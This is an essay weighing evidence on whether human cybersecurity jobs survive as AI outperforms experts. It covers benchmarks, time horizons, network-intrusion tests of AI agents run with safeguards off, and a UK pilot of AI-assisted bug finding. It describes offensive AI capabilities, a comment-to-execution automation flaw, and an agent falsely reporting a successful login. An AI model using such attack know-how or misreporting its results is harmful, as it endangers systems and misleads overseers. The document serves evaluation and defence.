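# Whether human cybersecurity roles persist as AI surpasses human experts

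## What security staff do and what it would mean for AI to surpass them

Cybersecurity protects computer systems and their data from people who would steal, alter or disable them. Much of the work involves vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, hardware or configuration that let someone do what they should not be able to do. Security staff look for vulnerabilities, repair them, watch for attackers who use the ones that remain, and decide how much risk an organisation will accept. Until recently, only people could do the skilled parts of this work. AI systems now match or beat most human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and they are improving at repair. Hospitals, companies and governments therefore have to decide which defensive functions should stay with people, and which must. The answer may vary by function because the functions differ considerably.

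### One flaw in a hospital's records

OpenEMR is a free, open-source program for keeping medical records. AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing software flaws, says more than 100,000 medical providers use it. In mid-December 2025, AISLE began running its analyser on OpenEMR's code. One vulnerability it found was in the interface that other programs use to request patient records. A requesting program can name the field by which to sort the results, and OpenEMR inserted that name into a database command without checking it. Anyone with valid access to the interface could therefore send database commands in place of a field name, a flaw known as an SQL injection. AISLE gives its severity as 10.0, the maximum on the standard scale.

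Turning a vulnerability into an exploit, which is a working method of attack, is a separate skill. AISLE described how an attacker could extract scrambled passwords or the contents of any table and, if the database account was allowed to handle files, run their own code on the server. Researchers build exploits to prove that a flaw is real. Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attempt a break-in, build them to show clients their weak points, and criminals build them for gain. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24908* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, recorded a proof-of-concept exploit by 26 February 2026. Eduard Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, found no public report of anyone using an OpenEMR flaw in a real attack, perhaps because many installations are behind firewalls or are kept up to date.

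AISLE sent its first batch of findings to OpenEMR's maintainers, who are responsible for its code, in mid-January 2026. Such reports need triage, which means deciding which flaws are real and which to handle first. Each real flaw then needs a patch, a change to the software that removes it. AISLE's system drafted a fix for every flaw. The company says the system produced the patch for one critical flaw independently, and that in other cases the maintainers adapted its draft. Version 8.0.0, released on 11 February, fixed the sorting flaw and most of the others. According to a press release, AISLE (2026), the maintainers patched all 39 issues that the company disclosed. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and AISLE does not say how much rewriting the maintainers did, though they kept control of what went into the code.

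A patch doesn't protect a hospital until it is installed. Suppose an English hospital runs OpenEMR, and NHS England, the central body of the National Health Service, issues a high-severity alert about the flaw. NHS England's *Respond to an NHS cyber alert* says the hospital should acknowledge the alert within 48 hours and complete its response within 14 days. The hospital's cyber security lead coordinates the work. Staff find out whether they run the affected version and on how many machines, install the patched version, and check that the installation worked. Sometimes the hospital cannot do this alone. After the discovery of a serious flaw in Medtronic's software for managing data from heart devices, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2023) pointed out that hospitals depend on device makers both to write patches and to deploy them, which can take a long time.

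Now suppose the hospital misses the deadline because the upgrade would break another system. Until it can install the patch, it relies on a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of analyst: tier 1 sorts incoming alerts, tier 2 investigates and escalates incidents, and tier 3 hunts for intruders the alerts missed and does forensic work. The paper cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, a filter that catches 99% of the real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts still produces about a hundred false alarms for every true one. Analysts under such a load start to skim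 alerts or suppress whole classes of them, so a careful attacker can go unnoticed.

If an analyst finds an intruder, incident response begins. In *Cyber first responders*, Martin Jarvis describes the work of NHS England's own response team, which he leads. The team handles hundreds of incidents a month. It includes clinicians because it has to weigh the risk of leaving an attacker inside a system against the risk of switching off a system that patients need.

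Someone also has to be accountable for the weeks when the hospital knowingly runs a flawed program. NHS England's *Principle* guidance on governance gives this role to the senior information risk owner, a member of the board or its equivalent with authority to accept the risk that remains. A risk owner is whoever may accept, reduce or refuse a given risk for the organisation. In its *Guidance for responding to an NHS cyber alert*, NHS England asks for that person's name, job title and date of acceptance, the protective measures in place, and a plan for reducing the risk. According to NHS England's *Release notes for the Respond to an NHS cyber alert service*, since 17 March 2026 a hospital cannot close an alert as "not able to implement" without sign-off from the risk owner or a delegate.

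Handling a single flaw involves only part of what security staff do. They also design systems, control who may log in to what, vet suppliers and train colleagues. But in the OpenEMR case, AI already does most of the discovery and some of the repair, while people decide what goes into the code, when to switch a system off and which risks to accept.

### Tasks, jobs and headcounts

Arguments about AI and security staff tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether a person must do the task of sorting the hospital's alerts. The second is whether the job of tier 1 analyst still exists at the hospital if software sorts them, perhaps to check the software's choices. The third is how many such analysts there will be. Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others.

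A job can continue after its main task disappears if other work replaces that task. ISC2, a professional body for security staff, presented a 2026 survey at *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026), a webinar held by the US standards agency NIST. Roughly two-thirds of respondents were spending more time than a year earlier deciding when to trust AI recommendations, and about as many were spending more time checking AI output. The number of security staff also depends on budgets, the number of attacks and the number of systems to protect. In the same survey, 56% said that AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff, yet Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* reports that cybersecurity job postings across the G7 economies were 9.5% higher in the six months to March 2026 than in the same months a year earlier.

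CyberEdge Group's *2026 Cyberthreat Defense Report* (2026), a survey of 1,200 security professionals in 17 countries, found that 80% expect AI to significantly reduce the number of people their current role requires, and 46% of all respondents expect this within two years. This forecast is about headcount, so a respondent could make it and still believe that a person must always do some part of the role.

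Confusing the questions also leads to bad arguments that security jobs are safe. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, a post by the organiser of a security conference, cites an estimated worldwide shortage of 4.76 million security workers and concludes that the profession is very unlikely to become overstaffed. That follows only if employers still need as many people after AI takes over part of the work, and the same post names tier 1 triage and routine reporting as obvious candidates for automation. A shortage also gives employers a reason to automate faster.

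For someone deciding what to hand over to AI, the questions about the task and the job matter most. Headcount matters mainly where too few people would remain to check the AI's work.

### What "superhuman" can mean

An AI described as "superhuman" may be better than the median professional or better than the best expert alive, and it may be better at one task or at a whole job. Anthropic, as quoted by Cisco, describes its Claude Mythos Preview model as "better than all but the most skilled humans" at discovering vulnerabilities. That places the model well above the median professional but below the best, on one task. It is safer to reserve "superhuman" for an AI that is better than the best human experts at a named task, because under a looser definition readers could mistake a result about finding flaws for one about running a hospital's defences.

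Ability at one task may not predict ability at another. AI models of the same generation can be strong at reading code and weak at reading logs. In a test reported by Black Hat MEA, the company Simbian asked 11 leading models to hunt for attackers in real Windows logs. None passed, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 4.5% of the malicious events. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the score is a weak guide to what AI can do now.

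AISLE compares the 38 catalogued OpenEMR vulnerabilities it found in one quarter with the 23 that a human team disclosed in 2018. The software changed between the two searches, and the counts don't measure how many flaws each side missed. The comparison is decent evidence that AISLE's AI is productive, but not much evidence that it would beat the best human researchers on the same code.

### Four grounds for keeping a person

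Informed people disagree widely about where this leads. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, forecasts that AI could remove so many flaws from software that much of today's defensive work loses its purpose. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek argues that AI agents are taking over the expert craft of finding vulnerabilities. Black Hat MEA expects the job to change but still centre on a person who knows when to trust the model and when to take control from it. Cisco sees people setting the objectives and limits while AI agents work within them. NHS England's position concerns responsibility more than skill. Its June 2026 letter to hospital leaders, *Board and executive assurance*, strongly recommends that every organisation formally appoint an executive responsible for cyber security.

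Those who want to keep people in a function may have any of four reasons, and each would fall to different evidence.

The simplest reason to keep a person in a security role is that the person does the task better. That reason no longer holds if an AI does at least as well as the strongest available human experts on the same cases under realistic conditions, including the rare cases where a mistake does the most harm. Some employers can use a lower standard. A small hospital cannot hire an elite researcher, so it should compare the AI with the analyst it can hire, and an AI somewhat better than the median analyst may win that comparison. A government deciding whether to keep its best team has to compare the AI with the strongest experts.

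A person who is worse than the AI may still improve the joint result if the two make different mistakes. Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a human reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules. The reviewer reduces total errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. If an AI errs in 5% of cases and a reviewer corrects half of those errors, the reviewer helps only by wrongly overruling fewer than about 2.6% of the correct answers. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%, that limit drops to about 0.25%. A reviewer whose performance stays the same can therefore go from reducing errors to adding them as the AI improves. The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but a missed intrusion can be far worse than a false alarm, so each side of the inequality usually needs to be weighted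 by the harm the errors cause. This reason for keeping a reviewer would be defeated if a trial compared the AI alone with the AI plus a reviewer on the same cases, including some built to fool the AI, and found that the reviewer added nothing or did harm.

Sometimes a law or an institution requires a person. NHS England requires one to accept leftover risk, and many boards and executives have legal duties that a person must carry out. An AI's benchmark scores don't change such a requirement, but it would stop protecting human roles if it turned out to permit delegation to software, or if whoever made it changed it. Even while it holds, an AI could take over much of the advisory work and leave a person to sign. NHS England already separates advising from deciding, since its guidance is that the Caldicott Guardian, a senior adviser on the confidentiality of patient records, should not also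 serve as risk owner. In ISC2's survey, half of the respondents said that a human decision-maker is held accountable when an action recommended by AI turns out wrong. A required signature establishes who is accountable for a decision, but doesn't show that the signer understood the advice.

The last reason is that the person is a reserve for when the AI fails, whether through an outage, an attack on the AI itself or a situation it handles badly. This reason can hold even if the AI is completely superior at the task, and it may matter more as an organisation comes to depend on the AI. But it holds only if the staff could take over in time. In its June 2026 letter, NHS England tells hospitals to test their backups at planned intervals by restoring systems and data from them, and to rehearse incident plans that include prolonged outages. A hospital can test its human reserve in the same way,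 by taking the AI offline in an exercise and measuring what the staff manage without it. The reason would no longer hold if staff repeatedly failed these exercises and training could not restore their skill, or if a second AI, built independently enough not to share the first one's faults, took over more reliably than they did.

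## Measuring AI against human experts at finding and exploiting flaws

Researchers have compared people with AI on security tasks mostly by testing how well they find and exploit vulnerabilities, but the studies measure different things. In some tests, people and AI work on the same network for the same number of hours. In others, researchers use people only to estimate how hard the tasks are, and several of the most striking recent results involve no human contestants. How well a result supports the claim that AI has passed human experts depends on who the experts were, whether they attempted the same task, how much computing the AI could use, and which protections the testers switched off.

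### How researchers estimate a time horizon

The usual measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert hours, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research non-profit, developed it for software engineering, and others have since applied it to security. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method in detail.

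Testers start with a set of tasks that a program can score, then estimate how long each task takes a human. METR recruits software engineers, collects about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of its 228 tasks, it couldn't get valid times and used a time supplied by an expert. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has a suite of self-contained security tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness. AISI says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it timed experts on over a third of these tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

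Next, the AI attempts each task, usually several times, and the testers record how often it succeeds. They then fit a curve that relates success to human time. METR's original version is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

where *t* is the human time, *p* is the AI's chance of success, *a* reflects the AI's ability, and *b* is the rate at which its chances fall as tasks get longer. To find the horizon, the testers set *p* to the success rate they care about and solve for *t*. Suppose *a* is 3.6 and *b* is 0.6, with time in minutes. The AI has an even chance when log₂(*t*) is 6, so its 50% horizon is 64 minutes. For an 80% chance, the left side of the equation is about 1.39, log₂(*t*) is about 3.7, and the horizon is only 13 minutes. A headline that leaves out the success rate is therefore very hard to interpret.

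The result also depends on how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model may read and write during a task. AISI sets a limit of 2.5 million per task so that it can compare models over time. It estimates that under this limit Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in its suite. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

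The resulting number is based on how long tasks take people. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that it is not the time an AI can work unattended, and the method ignores how long the AI itself takes. The number also doesn't show that the AI outperformed anyone. METR's human times come mainly from people who finished the task, so an AI with a 50% horizon of three hours fails half of the tasks that successful people complete in about three hours. But many working professionals might not finish those tasks at all.

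### Doubling times in security

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the length of security tasks that AI models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take human experts, grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute estimated an upper bound of roughly eight months for the doubling time. In 2025, it also tested the first model that could complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of human experience.

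By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024 and at 80% success. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI does not know whether they mark a new, faster trend. The 4.7-month estimate does not depend heavily on any single model, since leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI derives from METR's results on software tasks.

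However, few of the suite's tasks are still hard for AI models. Only six take experts eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for any of the six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The suite therefore can't measure how far these models' abilities exceed its hardest tasks.

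Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, reached broadly similar conclusions with different tasks. Its study grew out of earlier work. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, summarised that work as finding a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025 and a doubling time of about five months. The Lyptus study used 291 tasks and ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of roughly three hours. The professionals calibrated the estimates of how long each task takes, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of a newsletter about the study. They did not compete against the models.

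Lyptus also found that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with a budget of ten million tokens instead of two million. I would treat the higher figure with some caution. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, another summary, says the researchers reran only the tasks the model had failed, so a second chance may account for some of the gain. It also lists no task longer than 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond the data.

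Time horizons from different studies are not interchangeable. For mid-2025, Peters estimated a horizon of six minutes and AISI estimated more than an hour, both at 50% success. The studies used different tasks and set-ups, and Peters lists single-shot testing as one weakness of his study. The results support comparing models within one of these studies, but not measuring progress from a starting level in one to a later level in another.

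### An extrapolation and what happened to it

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. An expert's eight-hour working day is 30 times as long, or about 4.9 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model would reliably complete security tasks of that length after 23 months, in August 2027. At eight months per doubling, it would take 39 months, until around the end of 2028.

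By mid-2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. Six tasks are too few to estimate precisely its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, but the faster projection still looks about a year too slow.

The next projection could be wrong in either direction. The doubling time comes from a small number of models, and AISI nearly halved its own estimate in three months. Changes in the test can also look like progress. Increasing the budget in the Lyptus study multiplied the horizon by 3.4, the same increase as ten months of growth at the study's recent rate.

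A more basic problem is that doubling the time a task takes humans may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs and found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their data are about software engineering, and security tasks may behave differently. If security tasks follow the same pattern, a trend fitted to AI's early progress on short tasks would overestimate how fast it will progress on longer ones.

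Long projections also extend beyond the tasks that were measured. *The Customer Is the Builder* extends METR's software trend as far as a 2,000-hour working year, but it excludes models whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours and presents its dates as extrapolations that hold only if the trend continues. In security, a long self-contained task also differs from a long stretch of a job, so a 40-hour horizon would not mean that an AI could do a hospital analyst's week of work, much of which has no automatic scorer.

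### Ten professionals on a university network

The most informative direct comparison is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025). The Stanford-led team gave ten professionals and a set of AI agents the same live target, the computer science networks of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines. All of them could use a student-level account. The team paid each professional $2,000 for about ten hours of work, and counted only what the agents found in their first ten hours.

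The researchers built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model sends out other agents to investigate leads, and a separate module checks their findings before submission. There were two versions, one running on OpenAI's GPT-5 alone and the other on a mixture of models. The team also tried six existing agent set-ups. Two refused the task and one stalled, so those three found nothing.

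Each valid finding earned points for technical complexity and for severity. The best professional scored 111.4, the mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2, and the next two professionals scored 90.0 and 85.8. The GPT-5 version came seventh with 53.2, ahead of five of the ten people. Mixed-model ARTEMIS would also be second on severity alone and third on complexity alone, so its rank depends little on the scoring formula.

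ARTEMIS made more false reports than the human professionals did. Nine of the 11 reports (82%) from its mixed-model version were valid, compared with 55% from its GPT-5 version. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid reports. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately.

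The GPT-5 version, which came seventh, cost $18.21 an hour, and the mixed-model version, which came second, cost $59. Lin and colleagues highlight the lower price, but the version that came second cost about as much as an average American penetration tester, at about $60 an hour. Both AI figures cover only model charges and leave out the cost of the researchers who watched the agents throughout.

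The agents struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool operated through a web page, but ARTEMIS missed it and reported smaller problems with the tool instead. Its reliance on text commands helped with an old server, which both versions broke into. None of the professionals did, because they gave up when their browsers failed to load the server's page. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once, running up to eight agents in parallel, whereas one of the best professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found all of them. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than exploiting one.

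This is good evidence that AI agents could already outperform most of these professionals under these conditions, but the study had too few participants for meaningful statistical tests. Lin and colleagues recruited the ten participants through referrals and professional communities, so the group was not a sample of the world's best. Real penetration tests usually last one or two weeks, which might favour people who investigate further after a first success. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

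The models in that study are now well behind the leading ones. agentlab-fun lists two results from early 2026. Opus 4.6 found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries that had already been through millions of hours of automated testing. AISLE, the company behind the OpenEMR findings, discovered all 12 catalogued flaws in a January release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, including some dating to 1998. Any researcher could have reported those flaws first, and OpenSSL gets more expert attention than most software. I think this is decent evidence that AI now finds flaws that the best people miss, though nobody recorded how many hours people had spent looking.

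More recently, Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reported a similar advantage in speed and cost on internet-connected devices. Newer evidence about people concerns those with less skill. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that publicly available models had made it possible for non-experts to solve some security puzzles that had defeated both novices and fairly technical people using 2025 chatbots. This finding concerns who can carry out attacks, not how AI compares with an elite researcher.

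### Zero Energy

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising and measuring attack or defence. Its early ranges were small and undefended, and the attacker started inside the network. In spring 2026, a version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of them, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and a model has to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted way in.

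In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardened cyber range. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, and the still older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). At the pay rate in the Stanford-led study, $168 buys less than three hours of a penetration tester's time.

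The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, about 29 times the limit in AISI's time-horizon tests. Those time horizons are therefore a poor measure of what a model can do with a realistic token budget.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be on a real company's network:

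- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't describe the public versions.
- The network had automated protection on its machines but no security operations centre, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion.
- A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares this to starting with a foothold already in place, although the models still had no login credentials.
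- AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or accumulated old systems. Thesis9 notes that a smaller network has less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access, and AISI thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could improve these results.

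Twelve successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%, so GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly reliable on this network. But all the runs were on one network, and another design might have held up better. Zorz, Constantin and Thesis9 also report no attempts by human attackers. Some coverage contrasted the five-hour run with the five months spent building the network, but Thesis9 notes that this compares passing a test with writing one. The result is strong evidence of what AI can do unaided but only indirect evidence of how it compares with the best human experts.

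### FrontierCyber and the problem of used-up tests

Irregular, a company that tests what models can do in attacks, uses real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws in its FrontierCyber benchmark. A model may have to discover a zero-day (a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it) or exploit a known vulnerability in a realistic configuration. Irregular worked with OpenAI on *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

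| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Specialists' predictions of difficulty were not very accurate for these models. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The exception was the Elite tier, where neither model solved any challenges.

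During testing, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely deployed database system that let it run its own code on the server. It also found one in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which an attacker would normally also have to break. The company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

That does not contradict the result for Zero Energy, which AISI also calls hardened, because the two organisations are describing different things. AISI configured and connected the systems in its network according to good practice, but some protections were missing. Irregular tests individual products, some of which have several layers of defence that an attacker must defeat in turn. FrontierCyber's published scores also predate GPT-6.2 Astra, so they don't show whether that model could solve an Elite challenge.

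A high score on an old test can be especially misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit-writing. A blog post by the technology company noze, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 39.0% when OpenAI rebuilt the benchmark with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or some of the older ones may have been in the model's training data. Either way, 39% is the better guide to how the model would handle a newly disclosed flaw.

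### What "Critical" means

OpenAI rates its models' cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, and "Critical" is the highest rating. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says a model reaches it if it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also reaches it if it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

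In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. By 17 November, when it published the documentation for the GPT-6.2 models, it rated both Critical. A model can qualify for that rating by either of two routes. AISI considers that Zero Energy supports the rating, and the evidence fits the second route, because the models were given a goal and worked out the whole attack themselves. Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra do not establish the first route, because that model beat no fully hardened target.

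Neither route to a Critical rating includes a comparison with human performance. A model could be rated Critical and still be worse than the best human team, and one that beats every human team at some narrower task could fall short of the rating. Because the rating measures danger, someone deciding whether to keep a penetration tester needs other evidence.

### Where the evidence stands, task by task

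In the table, "above the best experts" applies only where AI has found what the whole field had missed. "Not shown" means the evidence doesn't establish an advantage over people, even where AI did very well. The rating for self-contained tasks is a judgement because experts supplied the times for AISI's tasks but did not compete with the models.

| Task | Main evidence | AI compared with people |
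|---|---|---|
| Finding long-missed flaws in well-studied open-source code | All 12 flaws in a January 2026 OpenSSL release (agentlab-fun) | Above the best experts, judged by output |
| Self-contained tasks of 8 to 12 expert hours | Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt (AISI) | Above most professionals |
| Ten-hour penetration test of a live university network | ARTEMIS beat nine of ten professionals (Lin and colleagues) | Above most professionals |
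| Taking over a hardened network with no active defenders | 23 successes in 23 completed runs by two models (Zorz) | Not shown; no human attempt reported |
| Exploiting current products | GPT-6 Astra solved 38% of challenges, none of them Elite (Irregular) | Not shown; no human scores reported |
| Breaking into fully hardened products | No successful attack by GPT-6 Astra (Irregular) | Not shown |
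| Avoiding detection by a team that fights back | GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on isolated evasion tasks (Irregular) | Not shown |

No security team tried to remove the attacker in either network test. On a real network, an attacker who spends 15 hours experimenting may set off alerts, lose access and have to start again. Evasion is also the only skill in Irregular's assessment that hardly improved between models, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%. This may mean active defence still helps more than the Zero Energy result suggests. It may also mean little, because defenders differ widely. A hospital with an overloaded night shift, for example, might not notice an intruder for days.

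The tests cover only part of a defender's work. RAND cautions that tests of attack alone leave out the help that AI gives defenders. The tests also don't measure how well a model repairs flaws, whether it can tell which flaw matters most to a particular hospital, or whether it can investigate a system without disrupting patient care.

Coverage is another gap. A run on Zero Energy counts as a success as soon as any route works, because an attacker needs only one, but a defender wants to know about all of them. On the university network, the ten professionals together found 49 distinct flaws, while the best of them found 13 and the best AI agent found nine. A defender who relied on any one of these testers, human or AI, would have missed most of what the group found.

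## Repairing what AI finds, and whether the repair work runs out

Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone by itself. Defenders still have to confirm that it is real, rank it against the others, write, test, and deploy a patch, and verify that the attack no longer works. AI now does part of the work at each step, but it has sped up some steps far more than others.

### The UK government pilot

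In 2026 the UK government tried the newest models on its own code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly, in-person hackathons across nine government organisations. The teams scanned code that departments had already published, because they could share it with AI companies after very little extra review. The centre gave the teams access to the models and let them build their own tools.

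One team ran each code repository through six AI agents, called triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each agent checked and challenged the previous one's output. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding because a backup mechanism was in place. After the agents finished, a team member checked every line by hand, determined whether attackers could reach the flaw, and dealt with false positives.

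Another team ran conventional scanning tools, which apply fixed rules, and ranked the results. A model used the ranked list as leads while it read the source code. Other agents tried to combine separate weaknesses into a complete attack, and a final stage checked whether each finding was viable. In a third design, a department that had audited hundreds of its services turned the audit into five sets of reusable instructions for Claude, so that any staff member could check any repository the same way.

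The teams reported 407 findings. The worst could let an attacker get past a login, read private data or run code. One was in the automation behind a key digital service. An outsider could post a specially structured comment on a proposed code change, and the automation would copy text from the comment into a step that executed it. The usual protection against unknown contributors covered proposed changes but not comments on them. An attacker could potentially have stolen the automation's access tokens and used them to approve further changes.

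Departments fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. They already knew about some of the findings and had other controls in place. The centre doesn't say how many findings were critical, how many candidates turned out to be false, or how many of the less serious flaws are still open.

It drew four lessons. The best results came from giving models narrow tasks inside a structured process. That structure mattered more than the choice of model, although the best findings still relied heavily on human experts to break the problem down and supply wider context. Triage was essential because agents produced candidate findings far faster than people could check them, and when review was weak, the extra work fell to security teams that were already stretched. Every finding still had to go through the departments' ordinary process for prioritising, reviewing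 and releasing patches.

### How the slowest step sets the pace

The pilot's tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 a finding. That excludes staff time, which the centre doesn't report. If a person took an hour to confirm each finding, the 407 findings would take one reviewer 11 weeks at 37 hours a week. At an assumed £50 an hour, confirmation would cost £20,350, more than the tokens. The models could produce another 407 findings the next month for another £13,000, while the reviewer was still on the first batch.

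If different people handle each step, the number of flaws an organisation can fix in a week is roughly

*F* = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

where each *c* is the number of flaws that one step can handle in a week. Say that AI finds 100 flaws a week, one reviewer confirms 37, and one engineer needs four hours to review, test and release each patch, which comes to about nine a week. The organisation fixes nine. Doubling the speed of discovery or confirmation only lengthens the engineer's queue.

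If AI confirms 90% of the findings itself and a person handles the rest, human confirmation falls from 407 hours to about 41. If different people confirm and fix flaws, the organisation still fixes nine a week. If one person does both jobs, the average time per flaw drops from 5 hours to 4.1, so that person fixes nine a week instead of 7.4. This 22% gain is useful, but much smaller than a manager might expect from a tenfold cut in checking.

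AI's mistakes reduce the gain. If 5% of the 366 findings it confirms are false, the engineer wastes about 73 hours on 18 unnecessary patches. Dismissing a real flaw saves time but could be worse, because the flaw stays open. An organisation that automates this step should therefore have a person recheck a sample of the rejected findings.

### Confirming and ranking

AI is already fairly reliable at recognising real bugs. Anthropic (2026) pays six outside security firms to review suspected flaws that its models find in open-source software. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real. The reviews covered only about 17% of all candidates (KIberblick's *Glasswing*, 2026), so they don't establish how many of the rest are real.

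Judging whether a real bug matters is harder. In November 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, received 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic's scanning service. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), they accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it warned about.

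So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified a real problem, close to the rate Anthropic's reviewers found. But only 11% identified what curl considers a vulnerability, partly because curl raised its threshold. Stenberg considers the reports high quality, except that they too readily label problems as vulnerabilities. He also found them far too long, which matters when reading them is the slow step.

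AISI had the same difficulty with its own research platform. Its paper *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which models that only read the source code produced the most "high" and "critical" reports. An experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Some were trade-offs that the designers had made deliberately. Reading code took the least effort to set up but used the most human time, and that time came from the most experienced engineers.

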